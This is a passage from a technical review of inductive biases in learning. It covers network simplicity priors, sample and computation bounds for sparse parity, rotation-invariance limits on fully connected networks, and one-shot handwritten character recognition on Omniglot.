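A further test shows that complex rules raise the error. The researchers set a ceiling on complexity and discarded every learned rule above it. All the learners did best when the ceiling equalled the target's complexity. As the ceiling rose above that, the error of a learner that gave equal weight to all permitted rules increased steadily, while the error of the scale-1 network hardly changed, because that network rarely produced complex rules.

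Changing the starting scale changes both the prior and how gradient descent moves, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. But the same Bayesian calculation predicts the results at both scales, which makes the prior the most likely explanation.

The scale-1 network does better than chance on simple rules, so by the no-free-lunch theorem it must do worse than chance on others. Complex rules are so numerous that doing very slightly worse than chance on each is enough to balance the average.

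### Simple in which language?

Some rules with low Lempel-Ziv complexity are rare in the prior. On five inputs, the string 0011 repeated eight times is the rule "answer yes when the fourth input is 1", and 1001 repeated eight times is "answer yes when the last two inputs match". Both are highly regular, but the matching rule did not appear once in 100 million random draws, and trained networks generalised less well on it. The prior-trained network of Marinescu and colleagues had trouble with a matching rule of the same form, and parity is a more extreme case of the same kind. The network's ranking of rules is therefore similar but not identical to the compressor's.

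This bears on Sterkenburg's objection to the idea of a simplicity bias, which is that any prior can count as one under a suitable description language. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a construction that assigns each rule a code of log₂(1/P) bits, rounded up, where P is the rule's prior probability. A rule with a prior of 1/1024 then gets a ten-bit code, and the most probable rules have the shortest descriptions by definition. Even a network that favoured bizarre rules would count as having a simplicity bias, so the claim that networks favour simple rules has no content until someone states the description language.

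Mingard and colleagues do state a measure of simplicity, and they did not derive it from the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues had already found that a rule's probability also tracks the length of the shortest logical formula for it and how rarely its answer flips when an input changes. These measures could have disagreed with the prior but mostly did not. The objection therefore does not defeat the finding, as long as the finding is limited to these particular measures.

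A link to universal simplicity is harder to defend. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs. Solomonoff induction gives each program of L bits a prior probability of 2^(−L), the chance of getting that program from random bits, so outputs with short programs are the most probable. It would eventually learn to predict any pattern that a computer can generate, but no computer can carry it out exactly, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever finish. Mingard and colleagues liken their networks to it because both keep every hypothesis and favour the simpler ones exponentially.

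We can learn little about rules on seven bits from the likeness between the network's prior and Solomonoff's. Solomonoff's probabilities depend on which universal computer runs the programs, and Ebtekar and colleagues note that for strings of a fixed length, such as the 128 answers that define a rule on seven bits, a suitable choice of computer can produce any distribution. Sterkenburg concludes that it isn't useful, or perhaps even meaningful, to treat the network's prior as a stand-in for "the" universal one. He regards the measured bias as a starting point for asking which kinds of data it suits. That seems right, and the question is also more practical for anyone comparing learners.

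### Theories of wide networks

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the point about languages but are more hopeful about universal induction. To address the problem, they measure program length relative to everything the learner can already look up, including software, data and earlier results. They prove that a predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction by more than a constant only if its code contains extra information about the data. On this view, a matched prior contains information about the task that the learner must have got from somewhere.

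Whether real networks come close to such a bias is still open. Ebtekar and colleagues describe two results that could help to explain one:

- Buzaglo and colleagues proved that in a wide network, a disproportionately large share of weight settings computes functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random setting that fits the data is therefore more likely to behave like a small network.
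- Jacot showed that, under certain assumptions, one measure of the size of a network's weights closely tracks the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. It isn't yet clear that ordinary training makes this measure small.

Both results concern small networks or circuits, which are not the same as short programs. A program can repeat a step a million times with one extra line, whereas a circuit without loops needs parts for every repetition. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) goes further and argues that minimising the size of the weights, as weight decay does approximately, is already a very strong prior for short programs. But that result applies to a trained network only if training finds weights near the smallest that could do the job. The theory so far makes a general lean towards compact computation plausible, but it has not proved that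 networks as people train them lean towards all short programs.

### From seven bits to images

Mingard and colleagues could repeat only part of their seven-bit analysis on larger problems. They trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small colour photographs. Larger starting weights and more layers again gave worse results on new images. For the digits, they measured complexity by how often a small change to an image would change its label, and larger weights again shifted the prior towards complex rules. When they randomised 25% or 50% of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the network more strongly biased towards simple rules shrank, as it had on seven bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a rule's probability also fell as its complexity rose in a four-layer image network.

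The pattern is the same, but the evidence is weaker. There are far too many possible labellings to calculate the likelihood, so nobody could check whether prior times likelihood predicts what the image networks learn. Independent evidence suggests that images suit a simplicity bias. In the preprint, Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that the digit images have 784 pixels but vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and that the photographs vary in about 35 out of 3,072. There is less evidence for text. An earlier comparison by Mingard and others, which included film reviews, found that gradient descent and Bayesian sampling choose labellings with similar probabilities. That supports the link between prior and training, but not the claim that the prior favours simplicity. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the progress in language models comes from biases that training adds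 later.

They also use the simplicity bias mainly to explain why large networks generalise at all, and much less to explain why one good network generalises better than another. Networks of many designs share the bias, so it can't account for most differences in sample efficiency between them.

If Zipf's law holds for all rules on seven bits, the 33 most common rules together have less than 5% of the untrained network's prior, and the million most common have about 16%. By contrast, Tenenbaum gave half of his learner's prior to 33 sets of numbers.

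Suppose a task only uses rules that depend on at most one of the seven inputs. There are 16 such rules, and a Bayesian learner that considers only these makes at most 4 mistakes. Even if they were the 16 most common rules in the network's prior, the least common of them would have a probability of about 1 in 1,400, and the mistake bound would be 10. Equal weights on all possible rules would give a bound of 128. The network's bias is weak in the sense that it is generic and covers a vast range of rules, but on simple rules it achieves most of the reduction in the mistake bound that a prior made for the task would.

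## Parity rules, where the gap can be proved

An untrained network's simplicity bias suits many short rules, but it hardly helps with parity. A parity rule picks out a hidden subset of the input bits and answers yes when an odd number of those bits are on. The rule is a sparse parity if the subset contains only a small number k of the n bits. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) compare a sparse parity to a light bulb with n switches, of which k work. Flipping a working switch always changes the bulb, regardless of how the other switches are set, and the learner must find the working ones from random snapshots of the switches and bulb. The number of examples needed in principle is easy to calculate, and theorists can also prove limits on how well gradient descent does.

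### How few examples are enough

With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible rules. A Bayesian learner whose prior is uniform over only these rules needs log₂ 19,600 ≈ 14.3 bits to identify the correct one, and it makes at most 14 mistakes.

Random examples supply the information needed to identify the rule almost as fast as possible. Two different parity rules disagree when an odd number of the bits used by only one of them are on, which happens for exactly half of all inputs. Each random example therefore rules out any given wrong rule with probability one half. After m examples, the expected number of wrong rules left is 19,599/2^m, about 0.6 for 15 examples and 0.02 for 20. Twenty examples therefore identify the rule at least 98% of the time.

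### What networks need

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained small networks in fifteen configurations on sparse parities with n up to 30 and k up to 4. Each training step used a fresh batch of 1 to 1,024 random examples. Every configuration had at least one learning rate at which it found the rule within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its 25 runs. Several network designs also solved the task with n = 50 and k = 3.

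These experiments measured training time, so they give only a loose upper bound on the number of examples needed. At 32 examples a step, 100,000 steps use up to 3.2 million examples. When Barak and colleagues reused a fixed training set, a network with 100 hidden units could learn from far fewer than n^k examples, though still many more than the Bayesian learner needs. With some of the smaller sets, the network first memorised the examples and began to generalise only much later.

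*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) directly reports training-set sizes for parities whose hidden subset is half of the bits. With 16 bits there are 12,870 such rules, fewer than in the 50-bit task, so 20 examples would again be plenty for a matched Bayesian learner. A standard three-layer network learned these rules reliably from 8,000 examples. With 22 bits, the Bayesian learner would need about 25 examples, and the network learned from 80,000. In the 16-bit task, the 8,000 examples covered only about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs and the network classified the rest correctly, so it wasn't simply memorising.

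Those figures depend on how long the network trains, so a count of the examples it needs means little without the number of steps. Paren also trained a transformer on 18-bit parities. After 10,000 steps, it classified 76% of new inputs correctly with 8,000 training examples but only 50% with 80,000, because it had not yet fit even the training set. With ten times as many steps, it reached 100% with the larger set.

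### Why the gradient carries so little signal

The mathematics is simplest with "on" written as −1 and "off" as +1. The label is then the product of the k hidden bits, and the correlation between two rules is the average product of their answers. The correlation is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. Any two different parities have a correlation of 0. If the true subset is bits 4, 17 and 42, a guess of 4, 17 and 30 therefore scores no better than a guess with all three bits wrong, and the learner can't tell from the score that it is close.

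Gradient descent relies on partial credit. The gradient is an average over examples, and with squared error the label enters it only through its correlation with functions of the input that the network computes. How large such a correlation can be follows from three facts:

1. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, and its correlation with the label is just the weight on the true parity.
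2. If the function's values lie between −1 and 1, the squares of its weights add up to at most 1. Over 19,600 candidate parities, the typical weight is then at most 1/√19,600, or 1/140.
3. An average over m random examples has sampling noise of about 1/√m, so a signal of 1/140 stands out only after roughly 140² = 19,600 examples.

In general, the third number grows as n^k. The argument comes from Michael Kearns's 1998 theory of learning from noisy averages, and it applies to gradient descent when the gradients are imprecise.

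A network does gain a small advantage from testing many functions at every step. Barak and colleagues work this out for a unit that switches on when most of its inputs are positive. The label's contribution to the gradient for input bit i is the average of the label times bit i over the inputs that switch the unit on. If bit i belongs to the hidden subset, it cancels with itself in the label and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. Otherwise the result is a product of k + 1 bits. The unit correlates slightly more with products of fewer bits, so the weights on the hidden bits get a slightly larger gradient. Detecting the difference takes about n^(k−1) examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For n = 50 and k = 4, that is on the order of 125,000 examples, whereas a Bayesian learner with the 230,300 possible rules as its hypotheses needs about 24.

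Once the push is detectable, it accumulates. The error stays near 50% for most of training and then drops abruptly, but the weights on the hidden bits grow throughout. Barak and colleagues considered whether the network might instead be finding the answer by chance. If so, some runs should have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. Making the network much wider should also have sped up the search in proportion, and it didn't.

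The network's prior doesn't explain the gap. A network with random weights has only a tiny chance of computing anything that resembles a sparse parity, but by the mistake bound, a Bayesian learner would make at most 50 mistakes even with a prior of 2⁻⁵⁰. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) proves a more general result about a learner that treats random weights as a prior and conditions it on data by Bayes' rule, without gradient descent. For one way of scaling up very wide networks, this learner needs only a fixed power of n examples to learn anything that a moderately sized network of the same depth can compute, including parities of any size. The paper doesn't claim that ordinary training finds the same posterior. Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling gave similar results on seven bits, but their results probably differ for parities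 on many bits.

### Data cost and computation cost

The Bayesian learner needs few examples, but it has to check every rule. Each example eliminates half of the remaining rules, so at k = 3 the total is about 39,000 checks, which is trivial. At k = 10 there are about 10 billion rules, and the learner needs half a million times as much work but only twice as many examples.

If the labels contain no errors, there is a method that takes less computation. Each of the 50 bits gets an unknown that is 1 if the bit is in the hidden subset and 0 if it isn't. In each example, the unknowns for the bits that are on add up to an odd number if the label is yes and an even number if it is no. This is a linear equation in arithmetic where only odd and even matter. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of solving equations by subtracting them from each other, finds the unknowns from slightly more than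 50 random examples.

| Method, with n = 50 | Examples, k = 3 | Work, k = 3 | Examples, k = 10 | Work, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every rule | about 20 | 39,000 checks | about 39 | 20 billion checks |
| Gaussian elimination | just over 50 | about 125,000 operations | just over 50 | about 125,000 operations |

Elimination doesn't use the knowledge that k is small, so it needs more examples than the Bayesian learner, and its running time doesn't depend on k. Noiseless parity is easy to learn by elimination but hard to learn from averaged gradients.

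But if one label in ten is wrong, the chance that 50 labels are all correct is about 0.5%, and a single wrong equation can ruin the solution. A Bayesian learner copes much better if it lowers a rule's probability when the rule gets a label wrong, instead of eliminating the rule. With this much noise, each label carries about 0.53 bits, so the minimum number of examples rises only from 15 to 27. The problem is the computation this learner needs. According to Edelman and colleagues, researchers widely conjecture that no method for noisy sparse parities does much better than trying all subsets, and some cryptographic schemes depend on that assumption.

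Networks tolerate noisy labels well, though they learn more slowly. Flipping a fraction p of the labels multiplies every correlation by 1 − 2p, which weakens the signal but doesn't change which bits it identifies. Barak and colleagues trained a network on the 50-bit task with as many as 49% of the labels flipped, and it still learned the rule. They take this as evidence that networks don't learn parities by a hidden form of elimination.

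Edelman and colleagues put data and computation into one inequality. Gradient descent can succeed on every parity only if

(number of weights × number of steps) / (τ² × δ) > ½ × (number of possible rules)

Here τ is the error in the gradient, which takes about 1/τ² examples to achieve, and δ is the probability of success. If the left-hand side is too small, then for some parity rule, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training run does not depend on the rule at all. A designer can increase the left-hand side with more data, a larger network, longer training or more attempts.

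The inequality gives only a weak bound for small tasks. For n = 50 and k = 3 the right-hand side is 9,800, and a network with 5,000 weights passes that in two steps with hardly any data. The inequality does prove that the total computation must grow as n^k. Experiments show that networks use thousands of examples on small parities, and the estimate of n^(k−1) for particular starting weights supports this finding. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks of bounded size need at least n^(k−1) steps on fresh examples. Theorists have proved this conjecture under some assumptions.

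One way to save data is to build sparsity into the starting weights. Edelman and colleagues start each hidden unit with connections to only s randomly chosen inputs. In a wide enough network, some units happen to start with useful connections and learn the hidden bits from fewer examples than the rest. When s is below k, each extra connection multiplies the width the network needs by about n/k and divides the number of examples by the same factor. Building in the knowledge that few inputs matter therefore reduces the data needed but increases the computation.

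### Learners that treat all directions alike

A network that starts with dense random weights treats all input positions the same. For sparse parity this is harmless, because it only makes all 19,600 subsets equally likely at the start, and 14.3 bits are enough to choose among them. But most such networks also treat all directions in the input space the same, which can greatly increase the amount of data they need.

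To rotate a set of inputs is to replace the features with mixtures of them. With height and weight as the two features, for example, a rotation of 45 degrees turns them into a scaled sum and a scaled difference. A learner is rotation-invariant if rotating all the training inputs and the new input in the same way leaves its prediction unchanged, or, for a learner with random starting weights, leaves the probability of each prediction unchanged. A fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit receives every input, has this property under ordinary gradient descent:

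1. A first-layer unit responds only to the weighted sum of its inputs. Rotating the inputs and the unit's weights together leaves the sum the same.
2. A network with rotated first-layer weights therefore gives the same outputs on rotated data, and has the same loss, as the original network on the original data.
3. The gradient for a unit's weights is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by a number that the rotation doesn't affect. The gradient rotates with the data, so the two networks remain rotated copies of each other after every step.
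4. Starting weights from a bell-shaped distribution have no preferred direction, so the rotated starting point is exactly as likely as the original.

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) shows that a rotation-invariant learner can need many examples when most features are irrelevant. Suppose the label depends on one feature out of n and is yes when that feature exceeds a threshold. Ng's proof starts from a harder family of rules, in which the label is yes when some weighted sum of all n features exceeds a threshold. By a standard theorem, for any learner there is a rule in this family, and a distribution of inputs, for which getting the error down to ε takes on the order of n/ε examples. Rotating the inputs so that the weighted sum becomes the first feature turns this into a one-feature task. A rotation-invariant learner makes the same errors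 before and after the rotation, so it still needs on the order of n/ε examples.

This bound holds regardless of the amount of computation, which is the main difference from parity. A rotation-invariant learner cannot use the information that the axes are special.

Learners that do favour the axes need far less data. Ng proved that with an L1 penalty, logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The L1 penalty is proportional to the absolute size of each weight and tends to set most weights to exactly zero. An L2 penalty, which uses squared weights, as weight decay does, leaves the learner rotation-invariant. Ng compared the two penalties with one relevant feature and 100 training examples. As the number of features rose to 1,000, the error stayed low with the L1 penalty but rose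 towards one half with the L2 penalty.

### Fully connected and convolutional networks

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) use the same symmetry in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of its input. A wide enough fully connected network can compute any function that a convolutional network can, so any difference in sample efficiency must come from how the two train.

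The first example is a very easy task. Each input has d numbers, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. A rotation-invariant learner's prediction can depend on a new input only through the angles between it and the training inputs. With fewer than d/2 examples, at least half of new inputs have their nonzero number in a position that was zero in every training input. Such an input is at right angles to every training input whether its sign is plus or minus, so the learner can only guess the label, and its overall error is at least 25%. A learner that uses one shared weight for all positions needs only one example.

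In the main theorem, each input consists of 2d random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. The label depends on whether the squares of the first d add up to more than the squares of the last d. Rotating the inputs doesn't change their distribution, so a rotation-invariant learner does equally well on the original rule and every rotated version of it. So it must be able to tell all these versions apart. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 independent angles, and the number of clearly different rules grows exponentially with the number of angles. Each label gives at most one bit of information, so the learner needs on the order of d² examples to get below a certain fixed error. A suitable two-layer convolutional network needs a number of examples that does not depend on d.

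Li and colleagues give a single task that is hard for every rotation-invariant learner, which is a stronger result than Ng's argument can provide. In Ng's argument, the hard task depends on the learner, so a task that is hard for a network with one learning rate might be easy with another.

They also give a version with explicit numbers, in which the learner predicts a weighted sum of the squares of d inputs, with unknown weights. To reduce the squared error to a fraction ε of the average squared label, a rotation-invariant learner needs at least (1 − ε) × d(d + 3)/2 − 1 examples. With 100 inputs and ε = 0.1, that is 4,634 examples. The convolutional network needs at most 100, one for each unknown weight.

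### How far the proofs reach

The rotation results cover plain gradient descent, with or without momentum and L2 penalties, provided that the first layer's starting weights come from a normal distribution. They do not cover Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so its results depend on the choice of axes. Shuffling the input positions still makes no difference to a fully connected network trained with Adam, and Li and colleagues use this to prove a weaker bound. Their task is to distinguish two adjacent lit pixels from two lit pixels with one unlit pixel between them, in a ring of d pixels. Any learner unaffected by shuffling needs at least d/10 examples to get below 25% error, or 100 examples for 1,000 pixels. A convolutional network needs at most 7 examples to learn the rule perfectly with 95% confidence.

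The parity results depend on the inputs as well as the rule. They assume independent random bits, so that no group of bits smaller than the full parity set carries any information about the answer. Few real datasets are like this. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) tests a parity of three hidden variables on input features that come in clusters. Once there were enough features, adding more hardly changed the number of examples the network needed.

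Theorists also chose all of these tasks because one kind of learner does badly on them. Li and colleagues tried a more realistic version, with small colour photographs in place of random numbers. They labelled each photograph by which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares, and convolutional networks again did clearly better than fully connected ones. But they had still designed the labelling rule to separate the two architectures.

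## Handwritten characters learned from one example

Handwriting is a more natural test than parity because nobody designed alphabets with neural networks in mind. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) introduced Omniglot, a data set of handwritten characters, and a Bayesian learner that recognises a new character from a single example about as well as people do.

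Omniglot contains 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, some of them fictional. Twenty people drew each character. The drawings are black-and-white images of 105 by 105 pixels (*Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised*, 2026), and Lake and colleagues also recorded the pen movements.

The main test is one-shot classification. The learner sees one image of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet and has to find the same character among 20 from that alphabet, all in one person's handwriting. Random guessing is wrong 95% of the time. Before the test, the learner can train on a background set of 964 characters from 30 other alphabets.

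One example can be enough to learn a handwritten character because an image carries much more information than a yes-or-no label. Its 11,025 pixels show the character's whole shape, but the learner needs a prior to judge how different the next person's version might look.

### Drawing programs as hypotheses

In Bayesian program learning (BPL), each hypothesis is a small program for drawing one character. The prior of a program is the probability that the following steps produce it:

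1. Choose how many strokes the character has, and how many sub-strokes make up each stroke. A stroke lasts from pressing the pen down to lifting it, and brief pauses of the pen divide it into sub-strokes.
2. Choose each sub-stroke from a library of simple pen movements. The probability of a movement depends on the one before it.
3. Choose the size and exact curve of each sub-stroke.
4. Choose where each stroke begins: independently of the earlier strokes, at the start of one, at its end, or somewhere along it.

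A capital T, for instance, could be a horizontal stroke followed by a vertical one that begins partway along it.

The same program gives a slightly different drawing each time it runs. The model adds motor noise to the curves and sizes of the sub-strokes, shifts the starting points, and stretches or moves the whole character. It then lays ink along the pen's path, which gives each pixel a probability of being black. The full model multiplies three probabilities:

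P(program, drawing, image) = P(program) × P(drawing | program) × P(image | drawing)

BPL learns a character by inferring a program from its image. It cannot check every program, so a fast procedure proposes plausible ways to split the image into strokes, and a slower search improves the best of them. The model keeps a few programs and weights them by their posterior probability.

The next task is to score a new image. Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, use the same approach in a later model and write the score as

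P(new image | example) ≈ Σₖ wₖ × max [P(new image | drawing) × P(drawing | programₖ)]

Here wₖ is the weight of the k-th program, and the maximum is over all the drawings that program could make. The first factor is high when the drawing matches the new image's pixels. The second falls when the strokes have to bend or shift more than they usually do between two people's versions of a character. As with the size principle, a program that can fit almost any image gives little probability to any particular one. The model also computes the score from the new image back to the example and combines the two scores.

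In one example from Lake and colleagues, the logarithm of the score was −646 for the matching character, and −1,276 and −1,794 for two others.

### Recognising and drawing new characters

BPL had an error rate of 3.3% on the one-shot test, and 40 people averaged 4.5%. Over the test's 400 trials, these rates correspond to about 13 and 18 mistakes, a difference too small to show that BPL is more accurate than people. The participants also answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

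The networks did worse. A convolutional network trained to tell the 964 background characters apart had an error rate of 13.5%. A Siamese network, which passes two images through identical networks and judges whether they match, had an error rate of 8.0%. A "hierarchical deep" model, which is probabilistic and specialised for one-shot learning, had an error rate of 34.8%, hardly better than the 38.8% from measuring how far apart the ink lies in two images. So BPL's success depends on its particular prior, not just on its use of probabilities.

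Lake and colleagues also tested whether people could tell BPL's drawings from human ones. Judges saw a human set and a machine set side by side and tried to identify the machine's, so 50% correct is the ideal result for the model. The table also shows the results when the researchers disrupted settings that BPL had learned from the background alphabets, or allowed it only one stroke per character.

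| What the judges compared | Full model | Learned settings disrupted | One stroke only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples of a given character | 52% | 80% | 65% |
| Films of someone drawing a character | 59% | 71% | – |
| New characters for a given alphabet | 49% | 69% | – |
| New characters with no alphabet given | 51% | 64% | 68% |

The 49% figure slightly overstates how hard it was to tell the machine's characters from the human ones. Of the 35 judges in that test, 8 were reliably better than chance and 10 were reliably worse. Those 10 could evidently tell the two sets apart, but they mistook the machine's characters for the human ones.

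Lake and colleagues note that BPL also misses some of what people see in characters, including parallel lines, symmetry and optional parts such as the crossbar on a 7.

### What the designers supplied

BPL's prior is only partly built in. Lake and colleagues designed its overall form, specifying that characters consist of strokes and strokes of sub-strokes, that strokes can attach to each other in a few ways, and that a moving pen leaves ink. They describe this knowledge of how characters are made as "prewired".

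The system learned its probabilities from the background alphabets. As *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains, it collected its library of pen movements from human drawings. It also learned where strokes tend to start, which movements tend to follow which, how often each relation between strokes occurs, and how much drawings of the same character typically vary.

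Both parts matter for recognition. BPL's error rate rose from 3.3% to 11.0% when the researchers disrupted what it had learned about variation between drawings, and to 14.0% when they limited it to one stroke per character.

The designed part also reduces how much the model has to learn. When Lake and colleagues retrained BPL on two different sets of only five background alphabets each, its error rates were 4.3% and 4.0%, while the convolutional network's rose to 24.0% and 22.3%. A model with strokes built in needs only a few alphabets to estimate which strokes are common, whereas a network trained only on images has to learn which differences between them matter.

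### Networks that practise one-shot learning

The convolutional network was trained on a different problem from the one it was tested on. Researchers soon turned to meta-learning, in which a network trains on thousands of small one-shot problems, made in this case from the background characters. The prototypical network, for example, converts each image into a list of numbers, then assigns a new image to the character whose list is closest to its own. Training adjusts the conversion so that drawings of the same character get similar lists.

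Prototypical networks had an error rate of 4.0%, and a method that meta-learns starting weights had one of 4.2%, but both were on an easier test, as Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) point out in *The Omniglot challenge*, a progress report on the first three years. The 20 characters came from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart. The background set was also larger. It had 40 alphabets, and researchers had quadrupled it to 4,800 characters by counting each character rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as a new one.

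When Lake and colleagues retrained a prototypical network for the original test, its error rate was 13.7%, about the same as the ordinary convolutional network's. The table gives error rates on that test for different background sets. The figures for five alphabets are averages over the two sets.

| Learner | 30 alphabets (964 characters) | 5 alphabets (146 characters on average) | 30 alphabets with rotated copies (3,856 characters) |
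|---|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5% | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | – | – |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% |

People's result is in the first column because they took the same test, although they did not study the 30 alphabets.

The attentive recurrent comparator, a network that compares two images by alternating between them, made fewer mistakes than BPL. Its training also used randomly stretched, sheared and shifted images. These distortions are a prior that the designers put in through the training data, because they train the network to treat a slanted or stretched character as the same character. Lake and colleagues object to the rotated copies because most people know only one or a few alphabets. That is a good objection to the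 network as a model of human learning, but it matters less for how much data must be collected, since rotated copies can be made from existing images.

However, the comparator can only compare images, while BPL uses one model to recognise characters, split them into strokes and invent new characters. By 2019, no network had attempted all five of the challenge's tasks. Several networks could draw new examples of a character, but Lake and colleagues found many of the drawings too varied, too uniform or blurred. They doubted that these would fool human judges, but nobody had tested this.

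### A bias learned from twelve examples

Neural networks can acquire a useful bias without a lot of data, although the prototypical network's trouble with five alphabets might suggest otherwise. Feinman and Lake (2018) give a small example in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*. They studied the shape bias, children's tendency to assume that objects with the same name have the same shape. In an earlier experiment, 17-month-olds learned four invented names over seven weeks of play. Objects with the same name shared a shape but differed in colour and material. The children then used shape to decide which objects other new names applied to, while children who had not had the play sessions did not.

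Feinman and Lake trained a network with 30 hidden units on a similar task. Each object was a string of 60 bits, with 20 each for shape, colour and texture, and its name depended only on shape. To test the network, they presented an unfamiliar object and three others, each matching it in only one feature, and checked which of the three was most similar to it in the hidden layer. This was the shape match 35% of the time in an untrained network, close to chance, and 80% of the time after training on three examples from each of four categories.

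Feinman and Lake set 70% as the threshold for a shape bias. The toddlers came close to it with two examples from each of four categories, though they also had experience from outside the experiment. A hierarchical Bayesian model, which learns what categories have in common while it learns the individual categories, needed a similar amount of data. A convolutional network given colour images instead of bits passed the threshold after six examples from each of eight categories. A large image network reached only 68% on a related test after training on about 1,000 categories with 1,200 examples each, but the names in its training data followed shape less consistently.

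The amount of data needed also depends on the bias. When objects were named by colour, the convolutional network needed only three examples from each of two categories, since a single pixel can reveal an object's colour.

The training sets were very clean, and in the version with bits, the network received shape as a separate group of inputs. The experiments show that a network can quickly learn which feature to attend to when the data make it obvious, but finding pen strokes in finished images is a much harder problem.

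### Programs with networks inside them

Like BPL, Feinman and Lake's 2020 hybrid model draws a character stroke by stroke, but it learns more of the details. One network uses the drawing so far to predict where the next stroke will start, another predicts the stroke's path, and a third predicts whether the character is finished. A conventional program turns each stroke into ink. BPL treats strokes as largely independent apart from a few fixed relations, whereas the hybrid learns from the background drawings how strokes depend on one another.

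The hybrid had an error rate of 5.7% on the original test, or about 23 mistakes in 400 trials, compared with 13 for BPL. Feinman and Lake attribute BPL's lead to its hand-designed relations, which keep the joints between strokes in place. The hybrid sometimes draws sloppy joints, but the new characters it generates are structured more like real ones than samples from BPL's basic prior are. It handled four of the five tasks, although Feinman and Lake judged its drawings by eye and did not test them on human judges.

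The hybrid therefore needs less hand design but loses some accuracy. It still relies on recorded pen movements and on the assumption that characters consist of strokes.

### Is this really learning from one example?

All of these learners start with some knowledge. The 30 background alphabets contain 19,280 drawings, and people who take the test have seen writing for years. One can reasonably object that Omniglot therefore tests transfer, meaning the use of knowledge from old characters on new ones.

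Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, tried to do without background alphabets. Their method fits ten overlapping bell-shaped distributions to the ink of a character and draws new points from them to get a thicker version of the character. It then compares two characters by how much they overlap, allowing for small shifts and rotations. Its error rate was 29% with 20 characters from one alphabet and about 16% when the characters came from different alphabets. They still used other characters to tune two settings, and they acknowledge that the method has its own biases.

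Their trials differed from those in the original test, but the gap between 29% and 3.3% suggests that background knowledge accounts for much of BPL's accuracy. Their result also casts some doubt on the drawing tests, because a system with no built-in knowledge of pens can apparently fool judges. Combined with a small network trained only on variants of the given characters, the method produced drawings that 20 judges identified correctly 52% of the time, the same rate as for BPL's new examples.

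The transfer objection holds for both kinds of learner, so a fair comparison has to count background examples too. BPL had an error rate of 4.2% after training on an average of 146 characters, while the prototypical network had one of 6.0% after training on 3,856, about 26 times as many. By this measure, BPL still needs much less data because of its prior.

The main weakness of this comparison is that BPL learned from pen movements as well as images, while the networks learned only from images. Some of BPL's advantage may come from this extra information, but the results don't show how much. BPL is also much narrower, because its strokes don't help it recognise a photograph of a dog, whereas a convolutional network can learn to recognise either characters or photographs.

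### Where the test stands now

The easier version of the test, with characters from different alphabets, is close to solved. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) cites accuracies of 97.6% for a method from 2018 and 98.7% for one from 2022. It also uses tests with 30 and 60 characters to find larger differences between its own method and prototypical networks.

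One-shot drawing has improved too. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) found that diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, draw more like people than earlier networks do. Their drawings were still less original and harder to recognise than people's. Some of this work uses an easier split of the data. *Latent Representation Matters* (2024) trains on all but three characters from every alphabet, so the test characters come from familiar alphabets.

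Researchers now also use Omniglot to study in-context learning, in which a network adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), a network receives two labelled characters and then another drawing of one of them. It can either copy the label from its input or use what its weights have stored about that character. In *Classifying the Unknown*, Simon, Mocaer and colleagues (2025) present Rosetta, a network that uses in-context learning to read sequences of unfamiliar symbols, given a few examples.

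General multimodal models, which handle both text and images, do not seem to have a published score on the original test. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tests a related skill, reading printed text. GPT-4.1 scored 83% on the Latin script and 20% on Telugu, while a Gemini model scored 95% and 92%. These scores probably depend on how much of each script the models saw in training, so they are weak evidence about learning from one example. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) is closer to Omniglot. It reports failures by vision-language models in judging whether one image of a character is a rotated copy of another, a task on which nine people made no mistakes, even in scripts such as Armenian and Malayalam. A high score on Omniglot itself would be hard to interpret, because the characters have been public since 2015 and could be in a model's training data.

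## Artificial languages learned from a handful of strings

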